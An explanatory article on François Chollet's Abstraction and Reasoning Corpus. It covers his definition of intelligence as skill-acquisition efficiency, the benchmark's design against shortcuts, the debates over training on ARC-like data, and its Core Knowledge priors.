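# The design of François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC)

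## Why Chollet built a test of learning instead of skill

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of 1,000 visual puzzles for testing people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems on the same problems. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published it in November 2019 with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that explains the reasoning behind it. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids changing according to an unstated rule, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The benchmark is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and has two successors, ARC-AGI-2 (2025) and ARC-AGI-3 (2026). AI systems did poorly on ARC until 2024. They have since come close to saturating it, according to *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether high-scoring systems can reuse the rules they infer.

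Chollet wanted to give AI research a target against which it could measure progress. In 2019 the field's best-known milestones were victories over people at games such as chess, Go and Dota 2. He thought these victories revealed little about intelligence, and that researchers kept pursuing them partly because nobody had agreed on a precise definition of intelligence. He thought the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, did not help because it relies on human judges who have no clear definition either.

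### What a task looks like

The format resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s. A grid is a rectangle of cells, anywhere from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colors. A task consists of a few demonstration pairs (3.3 on average), each with an input grid and its correct output grid, and usually a single test input. Here is a small task invented for illustration, with letters for colors and dots for background:

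```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test
R .  ->  R . . R      . B  ->  . B B .      G G  ->  ?
. .      . . . .      B .      B . . B      . G
```

The rule is to attach a mirror image to the right of the input, so the answer has G G G G in its top row and . G G . below it. The test-taker has no list of answers to choose from and must work out both the size of the output, two cells high and four wide, and the contents of each cell. The answer is correct only if every cell is right.

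Chollet allowed three trials per test input, to allow for slight ambiguities in a task and mistakes in entering the grid. After each trial, the test-taker learns only whether the answer was right. The score is the share of evaluation tasks solved, with no partial credit. Learning one task's rule, such as mirroring, helps little with the next task, which has a different rule, so the score measures how many unfamiliar rules the test-taker learned from a few examples.

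### The case against measuring skill

Chollet traces two ideas of intelligence through the history of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI in 1968 as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence in people. John McCarthy, another founder, was more interested in machines that could handle tasks nobody had prepared them for. Psychologists make a related distinction, which goes back to Raymond Cattell, between crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems). Chollet complained that AI researchers hoped for fluid intelligence but tested for crystallized skill, and he meant ARC to test only fluid intelligence.

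Chollet starts from the claim that developers can give a system more skill without making it any more intelligent. One way is to build in knowledge of the task. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, by searching through possible moves with methods its engineers had designed for the purpose. It needed none of the general abilities, such as planning and learning, that people use when they play chess. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell had expected in the 1970s that a champion program would need them because people use them. What the engineers learned from building Deep Blue carried over only to similar board games. Chollet compares such a program to the paper on which someone has written a proof, because the intelligence belongs to the author and not to the paper.

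The other way to raise a system's skill is to give it more training data. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

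Chollet's extreme example is a hypothetical program that plays video games using a lookup table. The table stores a very large number of game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and plays its move. With enough stored situations, the program could master any video game, because a developer can generate as much data from a game as the table requires. More data would make it play better without making it any better at handling situations unlike those it had stored.

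The table is a thought experiment, and nobody could fill one for a complicated activity in the real world. Chollet cites evidence that 30 million training situations were too few for a neural network to learn to drive by imitation. But the table shows that a system can score highly with almost no ability to generalize, that is, to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. It doesn't show whether a particular high-scoring system works like a table, and the brittleness of OpenAI Five is better evidence on that question. Chollet believed that the deep learning models of 2019 all generalized almost as little as the table, though he left open that their descendants might generalize more strongly.

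Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong player must have learned it with a general ability that would have been useful for many other things. A machine may have acquired the same skill in another way, in which case the skill is not evidence of general ability. Chollet uses this difference to answer AI researchers who complain that critics stop saying a task requires intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. He argues that the critics are right, because the intelligence on display was that of the researchers who found the method. He concludes that no single skill can demonstrate intelligence in a machine unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

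A test of learning has to control for three things that a score alone does not show: the system's priors (what it knew about the task before it started), its experience (the new, relevant information it received while learning), and the task's generalization difficulty (roughly how much the test differs from the practice).

### The definition, term by term

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how difficult the tasks are to generalize to. He also describes it more plainly as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". The definition separates a learner from what the learner produces. In ARC, the learner is whatever studies a task's demonstration pairs, and it produces a procedure that turns any of that task's input grids into the right output. *PotARCin* describes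 the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill.

To turn this into a formula, Chollet needed a way to measure knowledge, and he took one from algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity of something, written H, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. The relative version, H(X | Y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs X when given Y as input, so it is small if Y already contains most of X.

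Leaving out subscripts, the formula is:

```
intelligence = average over tasks of
   value × skill × expected value of [ difficulty / (priors + experience) ]
```

The scope is the set of tasks included in the average. Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving a task, and value is a weight that the evaluator chooses for success on it. The expected value is taken over the courses of training the system might go through, weighted by their probability. Courses that leave the system below the required skill add nothing, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower result.

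The remaining terms compare programs. Let S be the shortest program that performs well enough in the test, R the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, and L the learner as it was before training began. Then:

```
difficulty = H(S | R, L) / H(S)
priors     = [ H(S) − H(S | L) ] / H(S)
experience = sum over steps of [ H(S | L now) − H(S | L now, new data) ] / H(S)
```

Difficulty is the share of the test solution that someone would still have to write, given the simplest training solution and everything built into the learner. If the training solution already suffices for the test, the difficulty is zero. (Chollet's verbal definition describes the opposite, the share that the training solution explains, but his formula and his discussion of the zero case both give the unexplained share.) He also defines a simpler version that leaves out what is built into the learner. Including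 it makes the measure "developer-aware", meaning that whatever the developers put into the system no longer counts as something it had to work out.

Priors are the share of the solution already present in the learner at the start. Only relevant knowledge counts, so an encyclopedia stored in a system adds almost nothing to its priors for a grid puzzle. Experience is the sum, over all steps, of how much each piece of data could have reduced what the learner still lacked. Repeating material that a learner has already absorbed therefore adds no experience. If one learner absorbs what it needs in ten steps and another needs a hundred steps of the same material, the first has ten steps of experience and the second has a hundred.

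Chollet illustrates difficulty with three labeled points on a line: −0.75 is false, 0.15 is true and −0.1 is true. A program trains on the first two. One of the shortest rules that fit them is "true if x is greater than 0", but this rule mislabels the third point as false. A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 lies 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. That program is longer, and its extra length doesn't improve its fit to the training points. Chollet concludes that the most compact summary of past data may leave out information needed for future cases, so intelligence is more than finding the simplest rule that fits.

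The example shows that the simplest rule can fail, but it does not show that storing the data is generally better. If the third point's label had been false, "greater than 0" would have been right and the nearest neighbor wrong. The first two points don't determine which case will arise, so a learner needs some prior assumption to decide. This is why the formula includes priors.

A second, hypothetical example shows how the terms combine. Two systems reach the same skill on a task of the same value, so skill and task value cancel in the comparison. System A started with little built-in knowledge and learned the task, while System B's developers programmed most of the solution into it.

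| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Difficulty / (priors + experience) | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.05 |

By Chollet's measure, System A is about fifteen times as intelligent as System B on this task, although a conventional benchmark would score them equally. Hard-coding lowers B's result in two ways, because it raises the priors in the denominator and reduces the difficulty in the numerator. Apart from small constants, difficulty cannot exceed one minus the priors, so a system that starts with nine-tenths of the answer has at most a tenth left to find.

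None of these quantities appears in an ARC score. Chollet lists this among the benchmark's weaknesses. He had no figure for the generalization difficulty of any task and hoped to estimate it later from how well people did. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI evaluation specialist whose work Chollet drew on, writes in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) that the formalism "plays no operative role in the test". The score is only loosely connected to the formalism. Every test-taker gets the same few demonstration pairs, and the tasks call for little prior knowledge. If test-takers also start from similar priors, the bottom of the fraction is about the same for all of them, and the number of tasks solved becomes a fair stand-in for efficiency. That condition is hard to enforce, and it can't be checked from the score alone.

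### Objections to the definition

The most technical objection is that nobody can calculate the formula, because no algorithm finds the shortest program for an arbitrary output. The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich, in a dialogue titled *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the shortest program's true length. Finding shorter programs lowers the estimate but doesn't show how far it still is from the true length.

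Gurevich also shows that the result depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes complexity by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but adding a constant to both parts of a ratio can change the ratio greatly. If a task's difficulty is 1/100 in one language, and another language adds 1,000,000 to both numbers, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. A trivial task in the first language is then one of the hardest possible in the second. Similarly, Michael Timothy Bennett argues in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) that complexity depends on the machine that interprets a program, so a measure built on it cannot be objective about the program alone.

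One reply is to fix a single language with as little built in as possible, and Gurevich accepts that this would work in principle. His example is extreme, and the constant added by the choice of language would matter little for very long solutions. But ARC rules are short programs, so the choice could matter a good deal for them. Chollet proposed only that researchers use a computable approximation. Hernández-Orallo has since shown that something similar is feasible for another kind of test. He generated sequence puzzles and estimated their difficulty from the length and running time of short descriptions, with a language model as the reference machine. Across twelve AI models, estimated difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79.

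ARC's own designers took a different approach. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report on the newest version from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, measures action efficiency, meaning how many moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game-like environment compared with a human baseline. An earlier report from the same program, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), predicted that this would allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency. Moves are easy to count, and the count reflects how much a player had to try before understanding the game. But it doesn't measure priors or any reasoning that happens between moves.

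Chollet's 2019 formula counts only information, so a system that tests a billion candidate rules on each puzzle scores no lower than one that finds the answer at once. He acknowledged this omission and listed computing power, time, energy and risk as factors that others might add.

Another criticism is that the evaluator chooses the tasks and their values, so two evaluators with different weights could rank the same systems in opposite orders. Chollet concedes this. He holds that all intelligence is relative to some range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range we can assess at present. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialized. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb when the goal is the longest route.

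In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that an intelligence that is "general" only within human limits is not general, and they call the usage a contradiction in terms. Their objection is mostly to the word "general". Chollet's measure works for any range of tasks that evaluators agree on, but its results mean nothing outside that range, so it cannot provide a single absolute scale for people, animals and machines.

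The broadest objection is that intelligence may be more than efficient learning. Gurevich doubts that such a sprawling notion reduces to one ability, though he finds it hard to deny that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence. He reports that others ask where creativity fits in. He also asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner with a rival concept called "educability", about the definition. Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but asked what phenomenon in the world it corresponds to.

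Joseph Chen raises the same worry with two examples in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). First, children learn faster than adults in many studies, so by Chollet's definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. What adults already know counts against them in the formula, which makes sense only if the aim is to measure fluid intelligence and leave out accumulated knowledge. Second, Chen asks which of two students is more intelligent if one learns faster up to 90 percent mastery and the other learns faster from there on. This objection is easier to answer because Chollet compares systems at a fixed level of skill, although the answer can change with the level. Chen also misreads the definition as assuming unlimited data, when more data actually lowers the result because experience is in the denominator.

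Chollet had answered much of this criticism in advance. He wrote that many definitions of intelligence may be valid, that his was not the "one true" definition, and that he wanted one researchers could act on. His definition meets that standard fairly well, even in the view of some critics. Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject his use of "general", grant that definitions based on learning provide a clear measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. They argue that definitions based on performance leave evaluators with an ever-growing list of things to test.

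## New tasks, few examples and resistance to memorization

A test of learning works only if the test-taker doesn't already know the answers. When the test-taker is a machine, its developers may have worked out the answers for it. Chollet therefore distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations the system itself has not met, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met.

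In the 1960s T. G. Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy questions like those in IQ tests. Suppose a programmer studies such a question, notices that the second figure is the first one turned by 90 degrees, and writes a program that turns figures. If the program then answers a similar question about new figures, this is system-centric generalization but not developer-aware generalization, because the programmer had already seen that kind of question and worked out how to answer it. In Chollet's view, the developers, rather than the program, are solving the test in such cases. IQ tests rest on the assumption that nobody has prepared for them, which is hard to enforce when the test-taker is a machine.

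Chollet also grades generalization by how far the new situations are from the old ones:

- Local generalization covers new examples of a known task. An image classifier that has learned from many photos of cats and dogs can sort photos it hasn't seen.
- Broad generalization covers a wide category of tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. One of Chollet's examples is a robot that can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.
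- Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks in any domain, which share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet's only examples are people and possibly other intelligent species.

Chollet designed ARC to test broad generalization. He contrasted it with game benchmarks such as CoinRun, which test a system on new levels of a game it has practiced. He considered these benchmarks tests of local generalization only, because developers know the program that generates the levels. ARC would become the same kind of test if developers could produce tasks like the hidden ones in bulk.

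### How the design blocks shortcuts

The variety of rules in ARC makes memorizing earlier tasks unhelpful, and Chollet thought it would also discourage programmers from solving the tasks themselves and coding the answers one by one. Neural networks usually learn by finding statistical patterns in large numbers of examples, and the three or four demonstration pairs in a task are too few for that.

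Chollet made most of the tasks by hand. An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo used a program to generate its questions. Chollet saw this as a weakness because such a program is probably simple, since a person had to write it, and anyone who reconstructed it could solve every question. He also wanted tasks for which developers could not easily generate extra data, so that nobody could raise a score through unlimited practice.

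As a last safeguard, Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks secret for private evaluation. He assigned 400 of the others to training and 400 to public evaluation. People can use the training tasks as a mock test, and a system can use them to learn basic concepts. Chollet did not expect practice on them to improve people's scores, though he had not tested this.

Later accounts mention only 100 private tasks. The breakdown that Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) give in *ARC Prize 2024*, a report on that year's competition, explains the difference:

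| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Everyone | Learning the format and basic concepts |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Everyone | Developers' own testing |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | Organizers, and companies whose models take the test | Scoring commercial models |
| Private evaluation | 100 | Organizers | Scoring competition entries offline |

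The two hidden sets add up to the original 200, so the organizers apparently split the private set in half. They introduced the semi-private set in mid-2024. Commercial models run on their owners' computers, so testing one means sending the tasks to the company. According to *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the organizers did not want companies to obtain the private tasks and possibly train on them.

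### Brute-force search

Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that the 1,000 tasks might overlap in their concepts, which could allow unintelligent shortcuts. He planned public competitions to find such shortcuts and expected any that existed to turn up quickly.

The first ARC competition took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, and drew 913 teams. The winner solved 20% of the private tasks with brute-force program search, a simple form of program synthesis (the automatic search for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs). In this method, the developer writes a library of grid operations, such as mirroring, cropping and recoloring. The computer tries the operations one at a time and then in sequences, keeps any sequence that turns every demonstration input into the correct output, and applies it to the test input. No deep learning entry scored above 1%.

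The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. A library of 100 operations gives 100 one-step programs, 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step programs. Brute-force search therefore works only on tasks whose rule can be expressed as a short sequence of the available operations, but many ARC tasks were of this kind. Chollet and colleagues found that 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one team in 2020, and that all these teams used some form of brute-force search. They concluded that a large part of ARC was not useful for measuring progress toward general intelligence.

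The 49% figure overstates what a single program could have scored at the time, because it counts every correct answer from any team, whereas a real entrant has to choose which answers to submit. But the best single entry using this method later reached 40%, so the conclusion holds.

This shortcut differs from memorization because the private tasks were new to the winning program, which had to find a rule for each one. But its developer could study 800 public tasks before choosing its operations. Keeping tasks private hides their exact rules, but developers can still anticipate the building blocks of those rules.

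### Repeated use of the same hidden tasks

The organizers used the same 100 private tasks in all four competitions from 2020 to 2024 and reported about 10,000 scores to entrants. Each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks. If a team changes its program and the score rises from 30% to 31%, the team learns that the change helped with a hidden task. By keeping the changes that help, a team can gradually fit its program to those 100 tasks without seeing them.

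*ARC-AGI-2* (2026) calls this a substantial risk but does not measure its effect. The scores it reports allow a rough check, because a program that owed much of its success to fitting the private tasks should do worse on the semi-private ones. The 2024 winner, the ARChitects, scored 53.5% on the private set and 56% on the semi-private set. The 2020 winner scored 20% and 17%. These differences are small and go in opposite directions, so they give no sign of a large effect. But the check covers only two entries, and the two sets may not be equally difficult.

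### The dispute over training on ARC-like tasks

The rules allow developers to train on the public tasks. Chollet had wanted tasks that would be hard to generate in bulk, but by 2024 developers could also train on large amounts of generated data. The programmer Michael Hodel released RE-ARC, a set of programs that produce unlimited new examples of the 400 training tasks, and another group released 400,000 synthetic tasks in the style of ARC.

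Critics argue that this kind of training produces the score. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 practiced on ARC questions instead of starting from scratch. The blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* argues more broadly that language models are learning to solve ARC puzzles, not to reason in general, and that their scores probably depend on how much synthetic ARC data they train on. Defenders reply that the training set is meant to teach the format. Each hidden task still has its own rule, which the system must infer from the demonstration pairs.

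Experiments on small models that learn only from ARC-type data help separate the two effects. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the Singapore lab Sapient, has 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Its developers trained it on demonstration pairs from 960 tasks, including the 400 public evaluation tasks on which they then tested it, and it scored 41%. For ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the competition's organizers repeated the training with only the demonstration pairs from those 400 tasks, and the model still scored 31%. The other 560 tasks had therefore added only about ten points. The organizers did not count this as leakage, because the model never saw the test answers and every test-taker receives the demonstrations.

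In that experiment, the model could still learn from one evaluation task how to solve another. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* removed this possibility by training a different small model on each task separately. The model scored 20% this way, compared with 44% when it trained on many tasks together. These results can support both sides, because the model solved some tasks from their own demonstrations alone but solved more than twice as many after practice on similar tasks.

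The 2024 competition also supports the defenders. Its most successful language models used test-time training, which means they kept adjusting their parameters on a new task's demonstration pairs before answering. Chollet and colleagues report that no model that predicted the output grid directly without such adjustment scored above 11%. Training on other tasks was not enough at that point, and a system also had to learn from the new task.

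The evidence on o3 is less clear. OpenAI trained the preview version on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that the model could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, but noted that the organizers had not tested a version without ARC training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 had no direct training on ARC. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 53% at its medium setting, compared with 76% for the preview's cheaper setting. That gap does not show how much the ARC training helped, because the released o3 was a different model with less computing power for each task.

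The organizers now believe that the leading models have overfitted to ARC in a new way, which *ARC Prize 2025* calls "knowledge-dependent overfitting". According to the ARC Prize Foundation, this could happen if a developer asks a model to invent and solve tasks, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeats the process. After millions of tasks, few hidden tasks would differ much from something the model had practiced.

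The organizers' evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which they presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor its colors. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's usual color code. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the material helped. *ARC Prize 2025* doesn't estimate the effect and leaves open whether the overfitting was deliberate. Some exposure would be hard to avoid, since the public tasks have been online since 2019.

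The organizers usually check for overfitting by comparing a system's scores on the public and semi-private evaluation sets, and they treat a gap of more than ten percentage points as a warning. This can catch a system that has memorized public answers, but it would miss one that had practiced on millions of similar tasks, because that system would do well on both sets. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* and could not tell whether the higher scores of larger models come from better reasoning or from contamination and tuning to the benchmark. A direct test would be to train the same large model with and without ARC-like data and compare the two versions on hidden tasks.

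Training on public tasks is within the rules and does not reveal the hidden answers, as its defenders say. But the ARC score does not measure how much practice a system needed. By Chollet's definition, a system that needs a million practice tasks is less intelligent than one that reaches the same score with 400.

### Whether a solved task means a learned rule

A system could also produce the right grid without having learned the rule in a form it can reuse. In September 2026 a team at the Santa Fe Institute tested this with *PotARCin*, using five leading models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving each of the 400 public training tasks in the usual way, a model had to use the same rule in five others:

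- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five pairs of grids follow it
- create a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backward from an output grid to a possible input

The models produced the correct output grid on 63% to 89% of the tasks, but they passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58%. Individual models dropped by 25 to 52 percentage points. The team also made 50 new tasks by hand, which no model could have seen, and the models passed all five tests on only 1% to 8% of them. The new tasks were probably harder than the public ones, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the difference.

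Some of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Ordinary unreliability also contributes. The team retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed every test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, modestly more than the 20.2% from repeating a single type of test five times.

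The strongest evidence is that models often failed to follow rules they had stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but then made a mistake on another test, its mistaken answer matched the program's output only 21% of the time on the public tasks.

This shows that a correct output grid is weak evidence that a system can use the rule in other ways. It does not prove that the models had memorized the tasks, since many of their programs worked on new examples. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. The study also has no formal human baseline, so it is unclear how many people would pass all five tests.

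### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format and is meant to block the shortcuts that the competitions exposed. Its designers compared the tasks by eye and removed overlaps where they judged that one program would probably solve two tasks. This addressed Chollet's 2019 concern about overlap, although they relied on judgment rather than measurement.

To make brute-force search harder, the designers used larger grids with more objects and combined several rules in one task. Some tasks require several steps, each depending on the result of the last. In others, a detail such as the color of an outline determines how the rule applies, or a symbol has a meaning the test-taker must work out from the demonstrations. Rules like these need longer programs, and the number of candidate programs a search must try grows steeply with program length.

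Early results suggest this worked. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that the winning program from 2020 scored 17% on ARC's semi-private set and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2's. The ARChitects' 2024 entry's score fell from 56% to 2.5%. The designers regard scores below 5% as mostly noise.

The organizers also stopped using one hidden set for both feedback and the final ranking. In the 2025 competition, entrants saw their scores on 120 semi-private tasks as they worked, while a separate set of 120 private tasks decided the winner. Teams could no longer use repeated feedback to fit their programs to the tasks that determined the final ranking.

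The designers recorded the share of people who solved each task and used it to make the public and hidden sets equally hard. That share measures only how hard a task is for people. The designers still did not measure generalization difficulty, which depends on how much a task differs from what a particular AI system has practiced.

The changes also don't prevent a developer from generating large numbers of similar tasks and training on them, and the ARC Prize Foundation believes that this has affected ARC-AGI-2 as well. It now recommends that hidden tasks differ in kind from the public ones. For ARC-AGI-3, it also introduced a more explicit test of novelty based on program length. If one program can solve two game environments and is at most half as long as their separate solutions combined, the designers treat the environments as probably too similar.

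## Core Knowledge as the only assumed knowledge

Keeping tasks hidden stops test-takers from knowing the answers in advance, but solving an ARC task still requires some knowledge. Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that a system must make assumptions about data to learn from it. He wanted the tasks to rely only on assumptions that all people share from birth, and to list those assumptions.

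An evaluator could in principle use Chollet's formula to correct for differences in prior knowledge. But Chollet thought nobody could measure all of that knowledge in practice, so he recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. Evaluators can do this only if a test's designers state what knowledge they assume. IQ test designers assume a good deal of knowledge but never list it, and a hidden assumption can favor either people or machines.

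Chollet distinguishes three kinds of human prior:

- Sensorimotor priors are reflexes, such as a newborn's grasp, that help infants gain control of their bodies and senses.
- Meta-learning priors guide how people learn. One example is the assumption that the world consists of parts made up of smaller parts.
- Knowledge priors are about the world outside, such as what counts as an object or how to find one's way through space.

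ARC controls only for knowledge priors. Sensorimotor priors are too specific to matter unless someone wants to build an artificial body. Meta-learning priors matter a great deal, but Chollet regards them as part of the intelligence he wants to measure, so the test should not correct for them. He concedes that the boundary between meta-learning priors and knowledge priors is partly subjective. The brain's mechanism for navigating in two dimensions, for example, could count as knowledge of the world or as a specialized way of learning about it.

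### The theory and ARC's version of it

Chollet took his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue that people start life with four separate systems, for objects, agents, number and space. Each system has a few principles and some characteristic limits, which researchers use to recognize it in infants, adults and other animals. Spelke and Kinzler present the theory as an alternative to two older views, that the mind is a single all-purpose learning device and that it is a large collection of special-purpose ones.

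Infants expect an object to hold together, to move along an unbroken path and to affect other objects only by touching them. They can keep track of only about three objects at a time. They expect agents, unlike inanimate objects, to pursue goals by efficient means. Their sense of number is approximate. Six-month-olds can tell two large sets apart if one is twice the size of the other, while adults can tell sets apart without counting at ratios of 1.15 to 1.3. The system for space represents the distances and angles between surfaces. A disoriented toddler uses the shape of the room to look for a hidden object and, under some conditions, ignores an obvious landmark such as a colored wall.

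Spelke and Kinzler also cite evidence from different cultures. The Munduruku, an Amazonian people with no words for exact numbers beyond three, compare large sets as accurately as educated French adults do.

ARC adapts the four systems to colored grids:

- **Objects:** The test-taker must see touching cells, or cells of the same color, as one object (cohesion) and recognize the object when noise or another object partly covers it (persistence). Some tasks involve contact, as when one shape moves until it touches another or a line bounces off an obstacle.
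- **Goal-directedness:** Some grids look like the beginning and end of a purposeful action, such as a line that turns at obstacles to reach a target efficiently.
- **Numbers and counting:** Tasks may require counting objects, sorting them by size, finding the most common one or repeating a pattern a certain number of times. Quantities stay below about ten.
- **Geometry and topology:** Tasks use lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying and the difference between inside and outside.

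Goal-directedness fits the format least well because ARC has no concept of time and nothing in a grid moves. Chollet thought this prior would probably be useful but might not be strictly necessary.

Chollet excluded from ARC language, learned symbols such as arrows, pictures of real things such as cats and dogs, and games that people may have practiced, such as chess. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a page on the reasoning behind the benchmarks, tasks in English would disadvantage people who don't know English and AI systems that had not trained on large amounts of text. ARC-AGI-2 follows the same rule.

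### The dispute over what is innate

The list of assumed knowledge is only as accurate as the psychology it is based on. Chollet called this one of ARC's weaknesses. He wrote that the exact nature of innate knowledge was still an open problem and that ARC might not capture it correctly. He wanted the test to change as psychologists learned more.

The theory has changed since 2007. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, a summary of her 2022 book, Spelke (2024) counts six systems: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. In the commentary *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that she treats core knowledge as simply the product of evolution and doesn't explain how it develops in a child. In another commentary, *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024), by contrast, believe that people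 have innate concepts but find six systems too confining.

Newborn infants and newly hatched chicks show some of the same abilities with objects, which is good evidence that some of this knowledge doesn't depend on visual experience. In fetal mice, spontaneous activity in the visual system resembles what the animals will later see as they move around, and Spelke tentatively suggests that similar activity before birth might prepare infants for moving objects. *Modeling infant object perception as program induction* (2023) raises the possibility that no special system is needed, because a general learning system could acquire the same knowledge from a small amount of data.

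A more direct problem is that ARC's tasks seem to require more than infants can do. Researchers often test infants by measuring how long they look, because infants look longer at what is new or surprising. In one experiment Spelke describes, four-month-olds saw a rod with its middle hidden behind a block. They treated the visible ends as one connected rod if the ends moved together, but not if the rod stayed still. In another, a toy duck and a shoe appeared in turn from behind a screen, and ten-month-olds showed no sign of expecting two objects when the screen was removed. Spelke concludes that infants track objects by their continuous motion and not by their form. In ARC nothing moves, and the test-taker must often pick out objects by color or shape. ARC also requires exact counts of up to about ten, whereas the core systems represent exact numbers only up to about three.

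ARC therefore relies on some things that children learn after infancy. ARC Prize now uses a looser standard, under which priors are "either present at birth or acquired very early in human development" with little explicit teaching. This answers much of the objection, because a fair comparison requires only that test-takers have the knowledge, not that they were born with it. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), from the US defense research agency DARPA, reports that developmental psychologists agree these abilities emerge early, though only some believe each one is a separate system.

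Human testing of ARC-AGI-2 also suggests that specialist knowledge doesn't help with the tasks. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and participants' occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. But these comparisons can't show whether participants benefited from knowledge that nearly all of them shared, such as what they learned in primary school. The looser standard also has no clear cutoff, so it is harder to tell whether the list is complete.

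### Pictures for people and digits for machines

People see an ARC grid as a colored picture, while language models usually read it as rows of digits, with one digit for each color. Most people would find the digits much harder to work with. A difference in scores between people and models could therefore reflect perception of the grid rather than reasoning.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning in models that accept images. A model first described each image without seeing the others, so the description could not give away the rule. It then attempted the task with the descriptions added. On Mini-ARC, a simplified version of ARC with smaller grids, this raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 8% to 20%. The team also examined the model's reasoning on 50 tasks. Without descriptions, it failed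 44, and the team attributed 39 of those failures to perception and five to reasoning.

That count probably overstates the role of perception. The team classified each failure by its earliest mistake, so if a model misread a grid, the count doesn't show whether the model could have found the rule. When the model had descriptions, perception failures fell from 39 to 24, but reasoning failures rose from 5 to 13. The instructions also told the model to look for objects, colors and shapes, which may have helped it decide what was relevant as well as see what was there. GPT-4o was an old model by then.

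*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared digits and images as input formats on 480 tasks from ConceptARC, an easier set of ARC-style tasks organized around concepts such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the tasks when given digits but only 6% when given images. People, who saw images, solved 73%.

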